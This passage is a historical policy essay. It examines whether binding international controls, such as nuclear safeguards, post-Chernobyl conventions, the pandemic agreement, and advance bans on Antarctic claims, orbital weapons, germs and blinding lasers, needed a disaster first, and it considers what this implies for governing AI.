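The method works well for material that a government has declared, but inspectors can learn little from it about anything the government has left out. Routine inspections took place at agreed points within declared plants, and Fischer notes that the 1971 rules restricted access inside plants even more than the earlier ones. The agreements did allow "special inspections" elsewhere, but before the 1990s the agency did not use that power to search for undeclared sites. A government could therefore enrich uranium secretly at one site while keeping perfect accounts at another. Barnard and colleagues had warned in 1946 about relying on inspection while governments ran their own plants.

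### A test in India and a secret in Iraq

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but it had not joined the NPT and the reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. The explosion caused no known deaths, but it alarmed nuclear exporters because a civilian sale had helped a country build a bomb.

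Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. In 1978 the countries, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common guidelines listing goods that they would export only under safeguards. The guidelines are a political commitment and become binding only where a country writes them into its export law. The US Congress passed its own binding rule in 1978, making safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities a condition of most American nuclear exports. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from a similar condition in its guidelines.

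Iraq presented a different problem because it had joined the NPT and accepted inspections. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to open its weapons programmes, and inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium. One method, which used giant magnets, dated from the wartime American bomb project. Specialists had thought it obsolete, and few had been looking for it. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly.

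The agency first made fuller use of powers it already had. In 1993 it demanded a special inspection in North Korea, the second country it found in breach of an NPT safeguards agreement, but North Korea refused. Other measures needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust and soil samples that may reveal undeclared enrichment. More than 140 countries have since brought a protocol into force, which makes it legally binding on them, but no NPT member has to sign one.

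Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries wanted little involvement from the IAEA when all was well, but gave it more to do after the Iraqi and North Korean violations and the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This supports the claim that some alarm helps, although in Iraq and North Korea the alarm was the discovery of a breach.

A secret nuclear programme can also serve as a warning only if somebody discovers it. Inspectors could search Iraq freely only because it had lost a war, which killed many people for reasons largely unrelated to its nuclear programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. A government that hid its programme better might have given no warning before its first test.

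### Whether the controls still hold

Enforcement has been weaker than detection. The IAEA can report a breach, but only the Security Council or individual governments can punish it. After the agency reported Iran, the Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then gradually reduced its compliance. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency the following month.

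The old dispute over the NPT's bargain also continues. In *29th July 1957* (July 2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna accused the IAEA of a "hyperfocus on safeguards" that left technical help to developing countries dependent on voluntary contributions. Iran has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but other countries have long argued that the controls receive more attention than the promised benefits.

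Rules between the nuclear powers have fared worse. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and let each country inspect the other's. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would also forbid underground tests, has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

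### Near misses, discoveries and the shadow of Hiroshima

The main steps differ in the harm that came before them and in how long governments took to respond.

| Event | Direct harm | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Well over 100,000 deaths | Baruch Plan fails | 16 months |
| Soviet thermonuclear test, 1953 | None known | IAEA statute in force | About 4 years |
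| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Very few deaths | Hotline and test ban | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese test, 1964 | None known | NPT opens for signature | Under 4 years |
| Indian test, 1974 | None known | Suppliers' guidelines | Under 4 years |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | None from the programme itself | Model Additional Protocol | 6 years |

The mass killing led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. The agreements followed a near miss, foreign weapons tests and the discovery of a hidden programme. The fastest response came after the near miss, when the test ban talks were already five years old. The list is biased, though, because apart from the Baruch Plan it includes only cases that ended in agreement. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and no comparable treaty followed. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 could not have prompted a treaty at the time, because Moscow kept it secret.

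One could reply that Hiroshima motivated all of these agreements. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and might have feared the missiles in Cuba less without that knowledge. Some of the scholars in Hatz's review make a similar point when they contrast the lack of agreement about AI's risks with the response to the bombing of Hiroshima. On this view, the disaster came before the agreements, and later events only reminded governments of it.

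Hiroshima was probably one reason why people took every later alarm so seriously. But it cannot explain when governments reached agreement, because they knew about it in 1946, when they failed to agree, as well as in 1963, when they succeeded. Weapons tests also demonstrated the bomb's power without destroying a city. Hiroshima's influence on the negotiators is clearest in 1945 and 1946 and harder to trace later. Eisenhower's speech does not name Hiroshima, although his audience already knew about it, and the NPT's preamble refers to the devastation that a future nuclear war would cause. Röhrlich points out that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent the spread of the bomb, so the shock alone did not persuade them to try.

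Governments can therefore adopt new binding rules without a new disaster each time. But all nuclear controls came after Hiroshima, so the nuclear record cannot show whether governments would bind themselves before a technology had done terrible harm once.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI has no equivalent of Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe list this among the main weaknesses of the nuclear analogy. They warn that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found several other common objections. AI has uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than international institutions usually do. Software is much harder to find and count than plutonium.

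Some of the works that Hatz reviews propose to avoid the last problem by treating advanced computer chips like uranium. A large AI model needs many specialised chips, few companies can make them, and inspectors could in principle count them. Baker (2023) argues that this could make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed before. But chips don't emit radiation that would help inspectors find them, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with plutonium. Chip controls would also have the same gap as the 1971 safeguards if they covered only the data centres that governments or companies chose to declare.

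Differences in incentives may be harder to overcome. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its security, which makes limits easier to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which more AI capability would add little. Boudreaux and colleagues also doubt that the leading powers will agree on broad limits before they share an idea of a stable balance in AI and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

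Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, identifies approaches that are likely to fail and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. Röhrlich draws the more sober lesson that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. She also argues that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Governments had to negotiate that line, and most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay.

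Unlike the first nuclear powers, frontier developers are subject to national law, so a government can oversee them without a treaty. That would not restrain the government itself, and the NPT is a poor model for a treaty that would. It required inspections only in countries without the bomb, not in the five that had it. An AI treaty on the same pattern would require inspections only in the countries that are behind in AI and leave the leading countries to supervise themselves.

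## Disasters that produced treaties and disasters that did not

Nuclear power allows a closer comparison than nuclear weapons because three reactor accidents hit the same industry within 32 years, and the IAEA existed throughout. Governments adopted no treaty after Three Mile Island and two within five months of Chernobyl. They rejected a proposal to strengthen an existing treaty after Fukushima.

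### Three accidents in one industry

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and several operator errors melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died, but about 140,000 people left the area. It was a near miss by the definitions used earlier. A presidential commission blamed poor operator training and the habits of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. In 1980 the regulator made an adequate emergency plan a condition of every operating licence. This rule helped keep the newly built Shoreham plant on Long Island from ever operating commercially, because state and county officials refused to join an evacuation plan, and the plant closed.

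American power companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. The institute inspects its members' plants and shares the results with the heads of the other companies. It relies on peer pressure and cannot revoke a licence.

Other governments studied the American findings and revised their training. The IAEA began sending safety review teams in 1982, but only to countries that invited them. In 1984 and 1985 it published guidelines on helping a country after an accident and on warning its neighbours. Efforts to turn these guidelines into treaties had not succeeded when the next accident happened.

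A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities told nobody abroad until two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation and Sweden pressed Moscow into admitting the accident. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands. The authorities moved about 116,000 people that year and more than 200,000 afterwards. Fallout contaminated farmland across much of Europe.

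In May the leaders of the main Western economies asked for a treaty on reporting accidents, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an early warning system. Government experts in Vienna drafted two conventions in about four weeks, drawing on the earlier guidelines. IAEA members adopted both on 26 September. Flakus and Johnson, two of the agency's officials, call this "a very short time span". The convention on notification came into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

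### What the Chernobyl conventions require

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers all reactors, including military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste stores and transport. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The government responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk and the IAEA what happened, when and where, and then supply information that helps those countries protect people.

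Under the companion convention on assistance, a country can ask other members or the IAEA for help. A government that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help, but it may refuse. The convention also settles in advance who directs foreign teams, who pays them and what legal immunity they have.

The conventions leave the government that had the accident to judge whether the release could matter to its neighbours. Governments do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they would do so voluntarily. Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors, requires compensation or penalises a government that fails to report an accident. A state may take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other state opted out of that clause when it joined.

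The notification convention is in force and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Its enforcement is more doubtful. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had occurred and faced no legal consequence. However, the amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia may not have breached the convention.

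Governments did not adopt rules on the safety of the reactors themselves until June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, when the Soviet collapse had left western Europe worried about ageing reactors to its east. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, members must act "within the framework of [their] national law", separate their regulators from the promoters of nuclear power, and report every three years to a meeting where other members question them. A government that cannot bring an old plant up to standard should close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the economic cost in setting the date. The convention covers only civilian power plants on land and has no penalties.

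### An amendment that failed after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people in Japan and disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Japan attributes one death to the radiation and over 2,000 to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed that international teams check about one in ten of the world's nuclear plants over three years. In September 2011, members instead endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that encouraged countries to host such reviews voluntarily.

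Switzerland tried again in December 2013, proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years. Governments would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed the amendment at a conference in Vienna in February 2015. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave different countries under different rules. The conference instead adopted a non-binding declaration with similar principles.

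National and regional lawmakers went further. Japan created a new regulator in 2012 and required plants to meet stricter standards before restarting. Germany passed a law in 2011 to close all its reactors. In 2014 the European Union adopted a binding directive with a safety objective close to the one Switzerland wanted worldwide.

### Why the responses differed

Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl harmed other countries, and it showed that no general treaty required a government to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident. The United States could correct the faults exposed at Three Mile Island by itself. Fukushima was an intermediate case, because winds carried most of the fallout over the Pacific and other countries measured only traces.

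The IAEA existed at the time of all three accidents, so its presence cannot explain why the outcomes differed. It probably does explain why the 1986 conventions were drafted so quickly. The Soviet Union was already a member, and both Cold War blocs trusted the agency's experts. According to an IAEA account of its treaty work, the agency's statute does not expressly mention drafting conventions, but the agency took the lead anyway.

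It also mattered whether a proposal was ready. There was nothing comparable to adopt in 1979 after the near miss at Three Mile Island, but that accident prompted guidelines that experts could start from when they drafted the treaties that followed Chernobyl in 1986. However, the Swiss amendment failed in 2015 even though it was ready, short and precise.

The remaining factor, political alignment, depended heavily on what the rule would cost. A promise to warn neighbouring countries costs almost nothing until an accident happens, and Gorbachev, who had announced a policy of openness, needed to repair his government's credibility. The Swiss amendment could have obliged the owners of old reactors to pay for improvements immediately. Three accidents are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of severity, since Chernobyl was also the worst of them. Even so, Chernobyl led governments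 to quickly accept duties that cost little, and the 1994 safety convention let each government decide most of its own spending.

### The pandemic and its unfinished treaty

COVID-19 killed far more people than the three accidents combined. Wilkinson and colleagues' Chatham House paper cites estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years). The virus spread worldwide, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, already had the authority to negotiate treaties.

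WHO members had acted faster after the much smaller outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease that killed fewer than 800 people, mostly in 2003. In 2005 they adopted stronger International Health Regulations, which legally oblige governments to report outbreaks that could spread internationally but set no penalties for failing to do so. SARS sped up a revision that had begun in 1995.

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. WHO members opened negotiations in December 2021. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), they wanted to prevent a repeat of failures in which wealthy governments hoarded medical supplies and blocked efforts to waive intellectual property rules, and drug companies refused to share their technology widely.

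The commitments in the draft pandemic treaty weakened as the talks went on. *Pandemic treaty textual analysis* (Anderson, Fenton and Crump, 2025) compares the guiding principles in the working draft of July 2022 with those in the text of April 2024. The number of principles fell from fifteen to five. State sovereignty moved from tenth place to first, and the later text dropped the accompanying responsibility not to cause damage to other states. The 2022 draft described fair access to affordable products as a requirement, while the 2024 text had countries "striving" to remove unfair differences.

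Negotiators of the pandemic agreement missed their May 2024 deadline and continued for another year. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) recounts the final rounds. The United States stopped attending after President Donald Trump announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. Some observers thought its absence, along with cuts to health funding, made the remaining delegations more constructive. The last dispute was over whether governments could compel companies to share manufacturing know-how. Delegates resolved it with a footnote defining "as mutually agreed", which keeps such transfers voluntary.

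Slovakia forced a committee vote on the WHO Pandemic Agreement, complaining that it violated national sovereignty. The committee approved it by 124 votes to none. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the 11 countries that abstained, among them Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, adopted the agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025.

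Most of the adopted wording would compel very little. Under the text the WHO (2025) published, governments "should avoid" unnecessarily large national stockpiles in a pandemic emergency. During a pandemic, they need only "consider" setting aside part of their vaccine purchases for countries in difficulty. The body that reviews compliance must be "non-punitive" and can only make recommendations. Arbitration requires the written consent of both sides. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccinations or travel bans.

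Under the agreement's firmest promise, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes, and in return participating manufacturers would sign contracts to supply the WHO in a pandemic. The target is 20 per cent of production as it is made, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. For international emergencies short of a pandemic, the agreement requires only unspecified "options" for access. Third World Network, an advocacy group, considers this far short of what African countries had proposed.

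The agreement does not yet bind anyone, because countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on this system. The annex was due in May 2026, but the WHO (2026) announced that members needed more time, and the deadline is now May 2027. Members disagree about control of pathogen data, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. African states want countries or regions to hold the data, so that manufacturers have to sign a contract before they see it. A rival view is that companies may obtain genetic sequences anyway. If so, a country that has shared a sequence has little left to bargain with and can reasonably worry about getting nothing back.

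The ninth round of talks on the annex ended in November 2026 without agreement, although News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair as reporting "considerable progress". Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications, which could take years.

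Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) puts much of the blame on a closing policy window. Voters wanted to move on, the drug industry lobbied hard, and some governments left the matter to officials. Wilkinson and colleagues emphasise that governments disputed the origin of the virus and blamed one another, a problem that could recur after an AI disaster with an unclear cause. They also point to the WHO's lack of enforcement powers, but this explains less because the IAEA could not enforce reactor safety in 1986 either.

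How much a rule demands of governments seems to matter here, as it did after Fukushima. A binding promise to share vaccines would take doses from a government's own voters when they most want them. WHO members did accept a less demanding change in June 2024, when they amended the International Health Regulations to add a formal alert for a "pandemic emergency". The amendments came into force for most members in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

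### Bank capital after the 2008 crisis

Financial regulators moved much faster. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks and coordinates reforms. The Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors had set common standards since the 1970s, published the Basel III rules in December 2010.

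The central change was a higher requirement for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its creditors lose anything. Basel III raised the minimum for the most reliable kind from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by their riskiness, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, which had needed $2 billion of this capital, now needs at least $4.5 billion, and $7 billion to pay dividends without restriction.

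Basel III is not a treaty, and neither the Basel Committee nor the Financial Stability Board can make law. The standards bind banks only after national or European authorities adopt them, as the United States and the European Union did in 2013. Supervisors can then inspect banks and punish violations. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries, which also suffered from the crisis, had little say in the new rules.

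The United States has since weakened some of its rules. In 2018 Congress relaxed supervision for many banks with assets below $250 billion, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023. Later that year regulators proposed rules to implement the last part of Basel III. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would roughly halve the planned increase in capital requirements for the largest banks.

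### How often great harm was enough

Chernobyl, Fukushima, COVID-19 and the financial crisis all did great harm, but none led to a treaty that imposed heavy duties on powerful states and penalized violations. Chernobyl came closest, leading to conventions that have lasted but require little of states. Six years after Charles Michel proposed a pandemic treaty, the Pandemic Agreement is still not open for signature.

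The record is better within national borders and in the European Union. Bank capital rules after 2008 and reactor rules after Fukushima were enforceable and restrained powerful companies. But the strength of the response did not rise with the number of deaths. Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to a licensing condition that helped close a finished plant, while the deadliest disaster has so far produced only modest changes to international law. These are famous cases, and people tend to forget disasters that changed nothing, so the true rate of success is probably lower than these cases suggest.

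## Treaties that banned weapons or territorial claims in advance

Governments have several times agreed to forgo a weapon or a territorial claim before it had done much harm. These agreements are evidence against the claim that binding rules always require a disaster first, but sceptics reply that states sign them only when they have little to lose.

### Frozen claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s, Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in February 1952 an Argentine party fired a machine gun over the heads of British scientists landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims, but the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) notes that both maintain a "basis of claim". Soviet scientists had built research stations for the International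 Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, and showed no sign of leaving. In 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries active there to negotiate. All twelve signed a treaty on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961.

*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) allows only peaceful activities south of 60 degrees south latitude. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It also bans nuclear explosions of any kind, a ban Argentina particularly wanted. Under Article IV, no country renounces its territorial claim or recognises anyone else's, but none may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim.

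The Antarctic Treaty's inspection rules were unusually open for their time. Each original member, and any later member with a substantial research programme in Antarctica, may send its own citizens to inspect any station or equipment at any time, and may observe the whole continent from the air. The Soviet Union accepted these rules at a time when it was refusing similar inspections on its own territory, where it had more to hide. The treaty sets no penalties, and a dispute can go to the International Court of Justice only if every country involved consents.

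The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little of military value in the Antarctic Treaty. The US Navy had sent about 4,700 men to Antarctica in 1946–47, partly to train for polar warfare, but neither country needed a base there. Argentina and Chile gave up more, because both regard their sectors as national territory and had to accept that new stations would not strengthen their claims.

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted, even though two of its members, Argentina and Britain, went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The fighting stayed north of the treaty area, and neither country withdrew. Leaving is difficult because members can withdraw only after an attempt to amend the treaty fails. In 1991 the members added a ban on mining, after Australia and France had refused to ratify a convention that would have regulated it and an Argentine ship had spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula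 in 1989. The ban may become more expensive to keep if minerals grow scarce.

### Bombs in orbit and property on the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 similarly bans its members from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or stationing them anywhere else in space. Members may use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes, and no country can acquire any part of them by claim, use or occupation.

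No weapon in orbit had hurt anyone before the 1967 treaty, though an American nuclear test had served as a partial warning. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled several satellites. The test ban of 1963 prohibited such explosions. In October of that year the UN General Assembly also called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the 1967 treaty made this legally binding.

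Both superpowers could have built orbital bombs, but neither had a strong reason to. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times. It is harder to maintain and aim than a missile on the ground, and it may fall to Earth by accident. The treaty did not ban ordinary long-range missiles, even though they pass through space.

The Soviet Union still tested and then deployed a missile in the late 1960s that would enter orbit and descend before completing a full circuit. The US government concluded that the tests did not breach the treaty, because the test missiles carried no nuclear warheads and did not complete an orbit. Compliance is also hard to check. Members may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice, but the treaty provides no way to inspect a satellite. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites.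 Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ban on owning the Moon in January 1967, neither could be sure whose astronauts would land first, so each had reason to prevent the winner from claiming it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 came a decade after the first landing and required much more. It calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits members to set up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining becomes feasible. American space enthusiasts and companies campaigned against it, and the Senate never voted on it. The agreement came into force in 1984 with only five ratifications and still has fewer than twenty members. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

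The United States has since moved in the opposite direction, with a 2015 law that gives American companies ownership of whatever they extract in space. The government considers the law compatible with the 1967 treaty. Nobody was mining the Moon in 1979 or in 2015, so the absence of a disaster cannot explain why the 1967 treaty succeeded and the Moon Agreement failed. It more likely failed because it would have made the countries most able to exploit space share the proceeds.

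### A ban on germs without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required states to give up weapons they already had. It was only partly anticipatory, because the Japanese army had spread plague and other diseases in China in the 1930s and 1940s, killing many thousands of people. However, American officials had given the Japanese scientists immunity in exchange for their data, and the attacks had little visible influence on the later negotiations.

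The United States had run a large biological weapons programme since 1943. President Richard Nixon ended it in November 1969 and ordered the army to destroy its stocks. His advisers had concluded that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Biological weapons also act slowly and depend on the weather, which makes them hard to use on a battlefield. Tests over the Pacific had nevertheless shown that they could cause disease over enormous areas, and they were far cheaper than nuclear weapons. Developing them further would have shown poorer countries how to threaten the United States. Public opinion contributed too. In March 1968 nerve gas from an army test site in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

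In 1968 Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons, since a ban on chemical weapons would take much longer. The Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to separate the two, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention took effect in March 1975, and members had to destroy existing weapons within nine months.

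Because this definition depends on purpose, compliance is hard to verify. The same fermentation tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and Western governments thought the weapons were of so little use that a country would gain little by cheating, so the negotiators left inspections out. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

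The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the truth emerged only after the Soviet collapse. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989.

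Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The chairman's draft of 2001 would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that inspectors would miss a determined cheat while exposing the secrets of drug companies and military research on defences. Two months later somebody began posting anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Even so, in December the US delegation proposed ending the negotiations, and they never resumed in that form.

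Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government now admits to having biological weapons. But the convention still has no inspectors, and the US State Department continues to accuse Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

### Lasers that blind

Lasers designed to blind soldiers are the clearest case of a weapon banned before its use spread. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, but the idea drew almost no interest for two decades. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in the campaign for the ban. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), she recalls that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction when Sweden and Switzerland raised them at a Red Cross conference in 1986.

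The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to find out whether blinding lasers were a real danger. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one, so the third meeting compared blindness with other war injuries. The ICRC concluded that the effects were horrific and that such small weapons would spread widely. In 1994 it sent out a brochure whose cover photograph showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Inter Press Service quoted the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, as saying that governments should ban the lasers "before the disaster begins".

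The forum was a conference called in response to a different disaster, landmines, which were maiming civilians in many countries. France requested it in 1993 to strengthen the landmine rules in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. Sweden insisted that the conference also be able to consider new protocols. Other governments complained that this would distract from landmines.

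By then the weapons were close to production. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army had a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) cites an estimate that the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing. Peters attended the conference on behalf of Human Rights Watch, which warned that governments, guerrillas and terrorists would all acquire such lasers unless states acted soon.

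In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. A Human Rights Watch report in May described ten American laser programmes, and the Pentagon began a review. In July, 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary to support a ban. On 31 August the army nevertheless awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first rifle-mounted lasers, part of a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. It cancelled the programme on 5 October, and the conference adopted the protocol eight days later.

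The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The US delegation helped keep the rule narrow, and armies may keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. An Austrian proposal that members consult one another about compliance also failed for lack of time, so the protocol has no compliance checks of its own.

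Lasers had already injured a few people. Peters mentions two American service members hurt in the 1991 Gulf War, and there were unconfirmed reports of laser weapons in the Iran-Iraq War. But no army had used them widely, and none is known to have done so since. The protocol came into force in July 1998, and the United States joined in 2009. Norinco reportedly made about 22 of its lasers before stopping in 2000.

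### An earlier promise about gas

The ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) called the blinding laser protocol the first ban on an undeployed weapon since governments outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. But the 1899 Hague conference had also banned an undeployed weapon, with a much worse outcome. States promised there not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, which no army had in service. Germany and France joined the ban, but the United States stayed out. Its delegate, Alfred Mahan, refused to support the ban because nobody could yet know whether gas would be less humane than other weapons.

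The 1899 Hague declaration against projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas had no inspectors or penalties, and it applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined it. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened almost 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain released chlorine in September, and soon both sides were firing shells filled with gas. By the end of the war gas had killed roughly 90,000 people.

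The laser protocol avoids one of these weaknesses. At first the American delegation wanted to ban lasers "specifically" designed to blind. France understood that word to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser that could also damage equipment. The ICRC pressed for clearer wording, and the final text covers lasers with blinding as "their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". But better wording would probably not have saved the gas declaration, because by April 1915 the armies in the west had been stuck in trenches for months and each side badly wanted a way to break through.

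### Whether states give up only what they do not want

Much of this history supports the sceptics. Orbital bombs were inferior to missiles, and Antarctica was a poor place for a military base. The United States gave up biological weapons after deciding that it was safer without them. Another declaration of 1899, in which states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, is even stronger evidence. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked useful, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia declined to renew it.

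Blinding lasers are the best counterexample to the strict claim that powerful states never accept limits without a disaster. The US Army wanted them, had working prototypes and had just signed a production contract. The Pentagon gave them up because of a treaty negotiation and the campaign around it, although the weapon had caused no mass harm. But the counterexample is modest, because the army had never fully fielded a laser weapon, the money involved was a tiny part of the defence budget, and American forces kept the lasers they depended on. Landmine casualties had also created the occasion for the negotiation, and Norinco's sales leaflet had caused some alarm.

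A stronger reply to the sceptics is that a promise can become harder to keep after a state has made it. A government that gives up something of little value today may find it valuable in twenty years, when it would no longer agree to the same terms. On this view, states should act early because they have little to give up, and an advance ban should be judged by whether it survives once somebody wants to break it. By that standard, the Antarctic Treaty has succeeded so far, the ban on gas failed, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons almost immediately.

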